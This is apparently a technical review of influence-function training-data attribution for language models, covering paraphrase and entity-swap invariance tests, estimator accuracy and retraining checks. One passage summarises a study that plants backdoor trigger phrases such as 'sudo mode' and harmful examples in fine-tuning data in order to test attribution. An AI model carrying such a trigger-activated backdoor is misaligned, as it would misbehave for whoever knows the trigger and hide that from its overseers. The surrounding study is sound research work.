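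Twenty of the reasoning questions asked for a slope and were the same for both models. The other twenty were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. Each model wrote out its working, and the scores cover the whole completion, not just the final number. The completions came from versions of the models fine-tuned to follow instructions, while the document gradients came from the versions before fine-tuning. The scores therefore don't reflect what the models learned about step-by-step answers during fine-tuning.

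Ruis and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the five million scores for each question and those for every other question. If documents help by teaching a procedure, a document that supports one slope question should support other slope questions to a similar degree. In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between different slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. The average between factual questions in the larger model was 0.03.

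Slope questions also look more alike than factual questions do. To allow for this, the researchers found the highest correlation between any question in a group and any question of another kind, then counted how many pairs within the group exceeded it. For the larger model's slope questions, this threshold was 0.30.

| Model and questions | Pairs above the benchmark | Highest correlation in the group |
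|---|---|---|
| 7B, two-step sums | 84 of 190 (44%) | 0.96 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 (63%) | 0.88 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 (73%) | 0.96 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 (18%) | 0.95 |
| 7B, facts | 5 of 780 (0.6%) | 0.63 |
| 35B, facts | 0 of 780 | Below the benchmark |

The benchmark is strict because it is the largest of many correlations, so a shared procedure may still partly explain a correlation that falls below it. Even so, Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features mainly explain the correlations between linear equations. These correlations averaged 0.16, not far above the 0.10 between the larger model's look-alike questions, which need no reasoning. The model was also less reliable at solving these equations, and met the 80% accuracy requirement only when the researchers restricted them to positive solutions.

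The top documents also recur across slope questions, but less consistently than the correlations might suggest. Documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. One is a JavaScript function that divides `y2 - y1` by `x2 - x1` and contains none of the coordinates from the questions. In the smaller model, 18 of these documents made 38 appearances in total, or about two questions each. In the larger model, 8 documents made 51 appearances, or about six questions each. If the numbers made no difference, a document in the top 100 for one slope question should be there for nearly all of them. Some of this turnover is probably noise around the cutoff, which admits only 100 of five million documents.

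A few documents show the pattern that the two-part test requires. A worksheet on the order of operations ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12 and reached the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums. A page of trivia ranked first for the question about the world's tallest mountain but reached the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, which the page also covers. A pest-control article that calls housefly larvae maggots reached the top ten only for the question about those larvae. Ruis and colleagues picked these documents as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is.

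The two models' scores are almost uncorrelated. For the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation was 0.02, and for the slope questions it was 0.03. The highest was 0.19, for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered identically. Ruis and colleagues infer that the larger model relies on very different documents from the smaller one, in line with the earlier finding that influence becomes more abstract with model size. Errors specific to each model could also explain the low correlations. Such errors might also raise the correlations within a model, since every slope question uses the same document gradients. But the correlations between slope and fact questions stayed low, and an error that affected all questions equally would have raised those too.

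### Significance in a pool of five million

Ruis and colleagues report p-values below $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for many pairs of questions of the same reasoning type. In a pool this large, a correlation of only 0.0025 gives a p-value that low, so the p-values don't show that the correlations are strong.

The size of the correlation is more informative, because its square is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation, and the correlation of 0.16 between linear equations accounts for less than 3%. The numbers therefore matter a good deal for the typical pair of slope questions, although the strongest pairs, with a correlation of 0.96, share 92% of their variation.

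Ruis and colleagues report a "strongly significant absence of correlation", with p-values around 0.004, for most factual pairs and for reasoning questions of different types. A p-value can't establish that a correlation is absent. It is the probability of a correlation at least as large as the observed one if the true correlation were zero, so 0.004 is evidence that some correlation exists. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the averages, because a p-value of 0.004 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0013, while the larger model's factual average of 0.03 is 67 standard errors from zero.

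The size of the correlations can still support their conclusion about facts. A researcher can decide in advance that any correlation below 0.1, for example, is too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls below that limit. With five million documents, the interval around 0.03 is narrow enough to fall well below it. The questions are a larger source of uncertainty, because each reasoning task has only 20 and the 190 pairs reuse them, so a few questions with an unusual layout can affect many pairs.

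### Look-alike questions and shared layout

Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording causes the correlations by adding ten control questions for reasoning and ten for facts to each model's set. Each control resembles a real question but includes the answer. For example, one control states that a line has a slope of −22, asks for the slope, and ends with the same instruction to think step by step. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the scores for the smaller model's slope questions.

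This rules out the subject and the wording of the prompt as the main cause, but not the layout of the working. The score covers only the completion, and the model answers the control by repeating in a few short sentences that the slope is −22. The real completions go through numbered steps or substitute values into a formula, so they can resemble one another in ways the control doesn't reproduce.

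The strongest examples show why this matters. Two slope questions in the larger model had a correlation of 0.89, and their completions differ only in the numbers. An influence score is a sum over the tokens of the completion, so the score of document $i$ splits into a part $b_i$ from the words that both completions share and a part from the numbers, $n_i$ for one question and $n_i'$ for the other. Suppose that the shared words contribute the same amount to both scores, that the parts are uncorrelated with one another, and that $n_i$ and $n_i'$ vary equally. Then

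$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(n)}$$

The correlation could therefore be 0.89 even if the parts of the scores that depend on the numbers were uncorrelated, provided that the shared words account for 89% of the variation. Ruis and colleagues remark that the numbers seem to contribute little to the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which their scores leave out, may determine the numbers.

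Some of the shared words express the procedure. A document that makes the model more likely to write "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)" has helped with the mathematics, unlike one that only makes "In this case, we have the points" more likely. Neither kind necessarily helps the model subtract 62 from 19. Scoring the formula, the linking phrases and the calculated numbers separately would show which of them the documents make more likely.

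The researchers concede that formatting explains part of the correlation. In the smaller model, the sums (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15 have a correlation of 0.94. Their layouts are very similar, and the first step gives 2 in both. The sums (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6 also share a procedure, adding and then multiplying, but their layouts match less closely and the correlation is 0.49. Among the factual questions, the highest correlation, 0.63, is between the chemical symbol for gold and the common name for a housefly larva. The facts are unrelated, but both answers are one short sentence that ends with a word in quotation marks.

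Layout doesn't fully explain the correlations either. In the larger model, a control about a line with a slope of 6 and a control about two bananas on a tree had a correlation of 0.35, although their completions look very different. Most of it came from documents with negative scores, which made the completions less likely. The correlation was 0.44 among these documents and about 0.2 among those with positive scores. A correlation over the whole pool combines agreement about these documents with agreement about supporting ones, so an entity-substitution test should also report the overlap among the highest-scoring documents.

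A better control would keep the layout of the working and change the procedure. One could ask for the midpoint of the same two points and edit the answer so that it states a formula, substitutes the values and gives the result, laid out like a slope answer. The reverse control would solve a slope problem in a paragraph of prose. If influence follows the procedure, the scores for a slope answer should correlate more with those for the prose version than with those for the midpoint answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuning examples, which has this crossed design, the format mattered far more.

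### Where the answers rank

Ruis and colleagues also checked whether influential documents contain the answers. They searched the top 100 documents for keywords, used a larger model to search the top 500 (the top 0.01% of the pool), and read the matches themselves.

| Model | Factual questions with an answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with an answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
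| 35B | 30% | None |

The 7.4% represents two answers, each pieced together from separate documents that each contain one step. Two out of 40 would be 5%, so the percentage seems to be calculated from a smaller total, but the difference from factual questions is large either way. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower rate.

If a model retrieved its working from memory, documents containing the answers to the steps should rank highly. But those documents must first be in the pool, and hardly any web page will contain the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47). A search of a random part of the pool found only three step answers for slopes and linear equations combined. For those tasks, the lack of step answers in highly ranked documents is weak evidence about how the model works.

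Sums on small numbers are a fairer test because results such as 5 + 4 = 9 are common. For 13 of the 20 sums, the same search found the answer to a step in documents ranked outside the top 500. This is good evidence that stating a result isn't enough to make a document highly influential. The evidence would be stronger with the ranks of all these documents, because a document can miss the top 500 and still rank high. For example, a list of sums that includes 4 + 5 = 9 ranked 2,140th for the question (5 + 4) × 2, above more than 99.9% of the pool.

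Per nat of information in the completion, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, and their influence varied less across reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models generalize from a broader set of documents when they reason. The look-alike reasoning questions showed larger and more variable influence than the real ones, so mathematical vocabulary alone doesn't produce the difference. However, in the larger model, the top documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which counts against the idea of a broader set. The researchers think this could be noise, because the top document in the most concentrated case was an irrelevant page about a lunar eclipse.

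The study covers only a sample of the corpus, so it may have missed rare documents that the models depend on. In that case, the reasoning scores describe only relatively minor sources. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found are relevant, and because it would be strange for a model to learn subtraction of small numbers from rare texts.

A later paper, *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), supports another finding by Ruis and colleagues, that code is influential for mathematics. It applied influence functions to a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on worked solutions. Mathematical examples contributed most to the model's performance in mathematics, but code also contributed substantially, and the pattern for its performance in code was similar. This doesn't replicate the correlations between questions, and no replication on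 other pretrained models has been found. In Ruis and colleagues' results, code was also overrepresented among the top documents for the reasoning controls, so part of its influence may come from the style of a structured answer rather than from the reasoning.

### New variable names in code

Consistently renaming the variables in a program leaves its behavior unchanged, whereas paraphrasing a text can slightly change its meaning. Any document from which the model learned the algorithm should therefore keep its influence after the variables are renamed.

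Grosse and colleagues included a query about obfuscated code for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. The top documents for the larger model included an ordinary Java implementation. Obfuscated code has few informative names for a word matcher to use, so the match suggests that the model processed the two programs in similar ways.

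The obfuscated binary search query is only one example, and to make it an invariance test, Grosse and colleagues would need to score the same Java document against a version of the query with readable names. The match could also come from keywords such as `while` and `return`, which renaming doesn't change. If the scored completion names the algorithm, a Java file with a function called `binarySearch` can match on that name, however obscure the code in the prompt is. A query with an equally obfuscated linear search would show whether the Java document supports binary search in particular or short search functions in general.

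Renaming can change a model's answer even though it doesn't change what the program does. Calling a search function `sort_list` may mislead a model into a wrong answer, which different documents would support. Neutral names such as `f1` avoid this problem, provided the model still identifies the algorithm.

### Swaps within one factual relation

Ruis and colleagues' factual questions are a poor test of fact-bearing swaps because they ask about unrelated subjects, such as mountains, insects and Shakespeare. Almost any method would return different top documents for them. A proper test would keep the relation and change the entity, for example from Belgium to Norway.

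The closest case to an entity swap is a control for the larger model. The original question is what the supernova remnant in the constellation of Taurus is called, and the model answers "the Crab Nebula". The control describes a fictional Goat Nebula in a constellation called Minotaur, then requests its name in nearly the same words. The scores for the two had a correlation of −0.03. That is encouraging, since the completions share a long phrase, but the control also changes the task from recalling a name to copying it from the prompt, so the low correlation may have nothing to do with the new entity.

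Fine-tuning studies come closer to testing swaps of both fact-bearing and incidental details. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented functions that each return the same value for any input, so the function's name determines the answer and its argument is incidental. The distractors that TRAK failed on amount to a fact-bearing swap, because they keep the query's format but name a different function.

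Their second task makes the incidental half harder. Each invented rule sends a type of object to a queue according to one attribute, so a vehicle might go to the queue "Birch" if it has stalled. The query describes an object the model has not seen in training, so its name is incidental, while its type and the deciding attribute matter. No gradient method found more than 32% of the right documents. In one case, the object names had the highest token scores in a correct document, which ranked 1,499th out of 1,500.

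Yu and colleagues trace this to the factor $1-p$ in the gradient. After training, the model confidently predicts the words that state the rule's outcome, so they contribute little to the gradient and incidental names outweigh them. Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, removes the factor. The largest scores then moved to the outcome words, and the same document rose to 12th place. But the correction works partly by favoring words that match the answer, so it should be tested with swaps that keep the answer the same.

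Researchers can also swap entities in the training documents. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, replaced entities in the documents that support a fact with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google. The altered documents consistently stated a false fact and shared fewer words with the query. In a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, gradient cosine ranked 62.6% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31.3% for BM25. In earlier benchmarks without such swaps, BM25 had often outperformed the attribution methods.

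This shows that gradients can find support that word matching misses, but not that they are specific to the fact. Hidden-state similarity found 62.5%, so gradients had almost no advantage over it. The plain gradient dot product found only 22.6%, fewer than BM25. Even after the swap, BM25 tended to rank one correct document at or near the top, which suggests that many useful words survived. Most importantly, Jiao and colleagues did not swap the entity in the query and check whether the old documents dropped in rank.

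A brief search found no pretraining study that swaps only the entities in a query, although the data for one exist. Chang and colleagues used one template per type of fact, so queries of the same type differ only in their entities. Comparing the top ten passages for each of the 56 or so queries within a type would show how often the same passages appear for different countries or people.

Relations with very regular wording would be the hardest cases. Oji and colleagues found that their English model was 92% to 100% accurate on capitals, continents and official languages, which texts often express in set phrases. A model with that accuracy will usually answer correctly both before and after a swap. But a page full of sentences in the form "The capital of X is Y" could support every query of that type by training the model on the pattern.

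TrackStar's correction for gradient directions that many queries share should reduce this problem. But for 20 slope questions, the shared directions would include those for the procedure, so the correction could remove support that an incidental swap should preserve. A researcher who tests both kinds of swap would need to estimate the correction from queries unrelated to either, because a method tuned for one kind may otherwise fail on the other.

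## Whether the scores are accurate enough for the test

An influence score is an estimate, so the result of an invariance test depends on the estimator as well as the model. Some estimation errors make attribution look less invariant than it is, and others make it look more invariant.

### Small changes near one set of parameters

The score estimates the effect of a small change in one document's weight, which can be very different from the effect of removing many documents that support the same answer. Suppose the model gives "George Washington" a probability of $n/(n+10)$ after training on $n$ supporting documents. With 1,000 documents, one more raises the log-probability by about 0.00001. A thousand scores of that size add up to only 0.01, but removing all 1,000 documents would reduce the probability to zero.

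This can distort a paraphrase test, because a common wording may have many more supporting documents than a rare one. If only 20 documents support the answer under the rare wording, adding one more raises the answer's log-probability by about 0.016, over a thousand times as much. The same document could then have a high score for the rare wording and a score near zero for the common one, even though the model learned from it for both.

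The curvature correction adds its own errors. It divides a match along a direction with curvature $h$ by $h+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping term. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. If that average is 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 gets a weight of $1/0.101 \approx 9.9$ instead of 1,000. Rare facts and rare names may both depend on such directions, so damping can hide real support as well as accidental word matches. Repeating the test with several values of $\lambda$ would show how much the result depends on it.

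Large models need further shortcuts. Ruis and colleagues tested theirs on a model with 124 million parameters, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those from a fuller calculation. They also compared their code with a public implementation of the same method. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, but the top-50 lists shared 46.7 documents on average, so about three documents in 50 differed even though the query was the same.

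Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both scored only the multilayer perceptrons. Grosse et al. defend this choice partly by citing earlier research that located factual knowledge there. But attention determines which earlier words affect a prediction, and rewording a prompt changes those words. If a document improved how the attention layers handle an unusual phrasing, its score would not reflect that improvement.

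Scoring only a sample of the corpus also affects the ranking. If the corpus had one trillion tokens, the 2.5 billion that Ruis and colleagues scored would be 0.25% of it, and the top ten documents in the sample would typically be scattered over the top 4,000 in the full corpus. Documents lower in the ranking have scores that are closer together, so their order changes more easily. To avoid missing rare sources, Sindlinger and colleagues took a fixed sample of five million sentences and added every sentence they had identified as relevant to a fact.

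### Candidates chosen by word overlap

A TF-IDF filter, which keeps only the documents with the highest word overlap, can decide the outcome of an invariance test before anyone computes a gradient. The version that Grosse and colleagues used simplifies to a sum over the tokens that the query $Q$ and the document $D$ share:

$$\text{score}(Q,D) = \sum_{t \,\in\, Q \cap D} \log\frac{C+1}{c_t + 0.5}$$

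Here $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $c_t$ is the number that contain token $t$. A document that shares no tokens with the query scores zero, and its influence is never calculated.

If the researcher filters separately for each wording, and only three of the original query's top ten documents pass the filter for the reworded query, the overlap can't exceed 3 out of 10, even if the model treats both queries identically. If the query is translated into Korean, the filter would admit mostly Korean documents, and the test would miss the influence of English ones. Using the original query's pool for both versions makes the comparison fair, but it still leaves out documents that match the query only in meaning.

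For most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues therefore scanned at least ten million unfiltered sequences, compressing the query gradients to make this feasible. They had estimated from the distribution of the highest scores that about five million random sequences would usually contain ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. Ten million is thus a reasonable number for finding influential sequences, though the scan may miss the most influential ones in the corpus.

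### Documents that match on one or two tokens

Even in an unfiltered scan, some top documents get nearly all their influence from one or two tokens, and Grosse and colleagues marked these as spurious. Their cutoff would exclude a document whose influence comes only from one occurrence of a two-token name, but keep a similar document if the name were three tokens long.

Excluding documents can inflate the overlap because the excluded ones are probably the most sensitive to wording. Suppose a list has ten documents, of which four match the query on a single token and six match its theme. After translation, the four drop out and the six remain, so the overlap is 60%. If the researcher discards the four before the comparison, the overlap among the rest is 100%, and the same model's attribution looks completely independent of wording.

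Errors may well explain the scores of some of the excluded documents. Grosse and colleagues list and mark the excluded documents for several queries, so readers can judge for themselves. Anyone running an invariance test should report results with and without the filter.

### How well EK-FAC estimates its target

Influence functions for large networks do not aim to predict the result of ordinary retraining. Their target is the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the parameters would change under a modified objective:

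$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

$\theta^s$ is the trained model's parameters, and $D_i$ penalizes changes in its output on training example $i$. The last term penalizes changes in the parameters.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this target by optimizing the objective directly. They used small networks for regression and image classification, and a language model with 810 million parameters for five of their queries. In every case, EK-FAC correlated better with the target than the plain gradient dot product. It did about as well as LiSSA, an iterative method that takes far longer when there are many queries.

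The result supports using a curvature correction, but it doesn't show that the top of a ranking is accurate. Each correlation covered 500 training examples. If those were chosen at random, there would be only about a 5% chance that they included any document from the top 0.01%, the part of the ranking that invariance tests use. The largest model checked had 810 million parameters, while the most thematic results came from the 52-billion-parameter model. Close agreement with the modified objective also doesn't show how closely that objective matches real retraining.

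### Removing influential examples and retraining

Ruis and colleagues directly tested the effect of retraining, though on fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned a model, scored its training examples by their influence on 50 validation items, and fine-tuned the original model again without the top-scoring examples. They compared EK-FAC with single-checkpoint TracIn (which amounts to a gradient dot product) and with random removal, running each condition five times.

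The table shows the results for the largest number of examples removed. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a higher value means more damage. DROP and RACE are both reading-comprehension datasets, with free-form answers in DROP and multiple-choice answers in RACE.

| Examples removed | Measure | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from Wikitext-2 (124M model) | Perplexity | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
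| 2,000 of 8,000 from DROP (7B model) | Accuracy | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 2,500 of 10,000 from RACE (7B model) | Accuracy | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest did the most damage in all three cases. This is good evidence that its scores identify examples with a real effect, including on accuracy, which influence functions don't estimate directly. Its advantage over TracIn on DROP is less certain, because accuracy varied by 5 or 6 percentage points between runs, and removing only the top 1,000 examples did slightly more damage with TracIn's ranking.

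The experiment lacks an important control for telling whether the scores reflect meaning or just shared words. Nobody removed the examples with the most word overlap, which might have done as much damage. The models also answered the same 50 items used to compute the scores, not reworded versions. Ruis and colleagues thought a similar experiment on pretraining data would take far too much compute for a 7-billion-parameter model.

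### The case that influence functions fail

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in November 2025. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They then ranked the fine-tuning examples with a gradient dot product and two curvature-corrected methods, LiSSA and DataInf, and compared these methods with hidden-state similarity.

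Each task has an expected kind of top example. When a model gives a harmful answer, for instance, the top example should be a harmful one from the fine-tuning data. In the backdoor task, the training data teaches the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase, so the top example should contain the same trigger. The table shows how often the top example was of the expected kind for Llama 2.

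| Task | Three gradient-based methods | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion of a sentence, 5 classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with 1 trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
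| Backdoor with 5 triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

The pattern for Mistral was similar. These failures are serious because several of the tasks look easy. Examples with the same backdoor share a literal phrase such as "sudo mode", so a method that only matched words should do well. With 8% harmful data, a random choice would be right about 8% of the time, and all three methods did worse than that on Llama 2. This suggests that the same few irrelevant examples kept ranking highest, which would also make rankings look invariant. In the published example, the top matches for an answer about insider trading concern recycling paper and linear regression.

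However, an example can belong to the expected class without having influence, and hidden-state similarity has an obvious advantage when the task is to find similar examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by hidden-state similarity produced better models. But a set of examples that produces a good model need not include the ones that caused a particular answer.

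They give three causes for the failures. One is that damping makes the curvature correction useless. If the Hessian has low rank, they argue, then $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, and the method reduces to a gradient dot product. The similar results for corrected and uncorrected methods fit this explanation. But low rank alone doesn't make the two matrices close. The correction multiplies a gradient's component along a direction with curvature $h$ by $1/(h+\lambda)$, which is close to $1/\lambda$ only if $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$. With $h=9$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the two factors are 0.11 and 10. Training gradients tend to lie along the few directions with high curvature, where the correction matters most.

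Another cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods changed erratically between checkpoints, while hidden-state similarity remained accurate. The result of any invariance test at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at the next.

They consider the most fundamental cause to be that changes in parameters don't track changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 90.71 with the harmful data. This is a weak objection to influence scores for a query, because such a score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient and so depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

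The study is strong evidence against trusting these methods on small LoRA datasets. It did not test EK-FAC or pretraining data, so it doesn't refute the results of Grosse and colleagues. But it does mean that the sound derivation of influence functions isn't enough reason to assume a paper's scores are accurate.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues studied the dispute in a setting closer to pretraining. Besides facts, they examined four grammatical patterns. One is the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct but "I'm playing anymore" is not. They used the same design as for facts, training a second model without the sentences that contained the pattern.

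The removal worked better for grammar than for facts. In models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on "anymore" and similar words fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sentences of the removed kind made up at most 86% of the best method's top ten for "There are few cars", 51% for "anymore" and for question word order, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

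K-FAC did best on all four patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest. These results are more favorable to influence functions than those of Li, Zhao and colleagues, and suggest that the correction matters in pretraining. Many of the remaining top sentences were also loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

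BM25, however, found the right sentences for reflexives every time and matched the best attribution method on questions. The attribution methods also relied heavily on shared words. Among K-FAC's top sentences that contained the right pattern, about 30% used a different word from the query for "anymore", but fewer than 3% did for reflexives and questions. A method that recognized the pattern should return sentences with "herself" and "themselves" for "himself" more often than that, unless the model learned each word separately, which is plausible for a model of this size.

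The low figures for facts are harder to interpret, because the removed sentences may not have been the source. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, only the full model answered 261 correctly. The two models' overall accuracies imply that only the filtered model answered roughly 160 others correctly. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, but the two models were also trained on their data in different orders. If retraining on the full corpus would also have changed about 160 answers in each direction, more than half of the 261 might have changed even with no sentences removed. No attribution method could then find the source of those facts among the removed sentences.

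### Attribution over many training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence as a change in the distribution of results over runs. In the simplest version, the influence of document $z$ on a measurement $m$ is the difference between two averages:

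$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(\theta_{\mathcal{D}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[m(\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z})\big]$$

where $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ is a model trained on the whole dataset and $\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z}$ is one trained without $z$.

Earlier studies had found that influence functions predict the effect of removing a single example poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that such experiments are not broken, just noisy. With $n$ runs on each dataset and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at two standard errors takes

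$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per dataset. If the log-probability of an answer varies by 0.2 between runs and one document changes it by 0.001, that is 320,000 runs. If removing a few hundred documents changes it by 0.2, eight runs are enough.

They also give a new justification for influence functions. Unrolled differentiation tracks a document's effect through every training step, and they prove that, under certain conditions, its result converges to the influence function as training continues, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. But pretraining usually stops before convergence, and the experiments used small networks, so the theorem makes influence functions more credible but doesn't show that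 they are accurate for a particular language model.

Changes in the average prediction can miss part of a document's effect. In one example, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made it vary much more between runs. A document might similarly make the answer to a rare wording more reliable, which a test on one trained model can't detect.

Their framework also covers a standard accuracy test, the linear datamodelling score. A researcher trains models on many random subsets of the data, then calculates the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, averaged over runs. Computing this score separately for each wording would help interpret an invariance test. If the predictions are accurate for the original query but inaccurate for the reworded one, a drop in retention probably reflects the estimator.

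### Retraining across wordings

The most direct check is to find the highest-scoring documents for one wording, remove them, retrain the model, and measure how much the answer's log-probability falls under the other wordings. Comparing these drops with the influence scores separates the estimator's errors from properties of the model.

| | Removal lowers the answer's probability under both wordings | Removal lowers it only under the original wording |
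|---|---|---|
| **Scores survive rewording** | The documents support both wordings | The scores overstate the shared support |
| **Scores fall after rewording** | The scores miss the shared support | The documents support only one wording |

Let $F_q(S)$ be the average fall in the log-probability for query $q$ after removing a set of documents $S$. With $A$ for the top documents and $B$ for a random set of the same size, the share of the effect that carries over to a reworded query $q'$ is

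$$T = \frac{F_{q'}(A) - F_{q'}(B)}{F_q(A) - F_q(B)}$$

Suppose removing the top documents lowers the log-probability by 0.50 for the original and 0.40 for the rewording, and removing random documents lowers each by 0.02. Subtracting the random drop from each gives $T = 0.38/0.48 \approx 0.79$. If retention is only 0.2 for the same queries, the scores fail to identify most of the shared support. The original wording also determined which documents to remove, so the drop for a third wording is a fairer denominator, as with any top-$k$ list.

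Removing random documents controls for the loss of text and the noise of retraining, but not for shared words. Controlling for shared words requires another set of documents that have low influence scores but as much word overlap with the original query as the top documents. If removing these worsens the model's answer as much as removing the top documents does, the scores add nothing beyond word matching. If removing the top documents worsens the answer to the Constitutional Convention prompt as much as the answer to the reworded query, those documents did not support the specific fact.

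Removing ten documents will rarely have a measurable effect on a common fact, because other documents state it too. The Persian data intervention had to remove every sentence naming a subject to bring accuracy near the floor. Rare or invented facts suit the test better, and the researcher should also remove near-copies. Alternatively, the researcher can continue training the model on extra copies of the top documents for one wording. This avoids redundant sources, but it measures what the model can learn from the documents now, which may differ from what it learned from them originally.

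A single retrained model can test many facts at once. With 400 facts, the researcher could randomly assign 100 to each of four conditions: removing the top documents, word-matched documents, random documents, or nothing. If the noise is independent between facts, averaging over 100 of them reduces it tenfold. Repeated runs are still necessary to detect changes that affect all the facts together.

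Small models need a manageable amount of compute. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments, including the training, would take about 730 GPU-hours. But small models are a poor choice for testing translation, since Grosse and colleagues found almost no cross-lingual influence at 810 million parameters. The practical option for translation is to continue pretraining a larger multilingual model on invented facts in one language, repeat that training without the top-scoring documents, and ask about the facts in another language.
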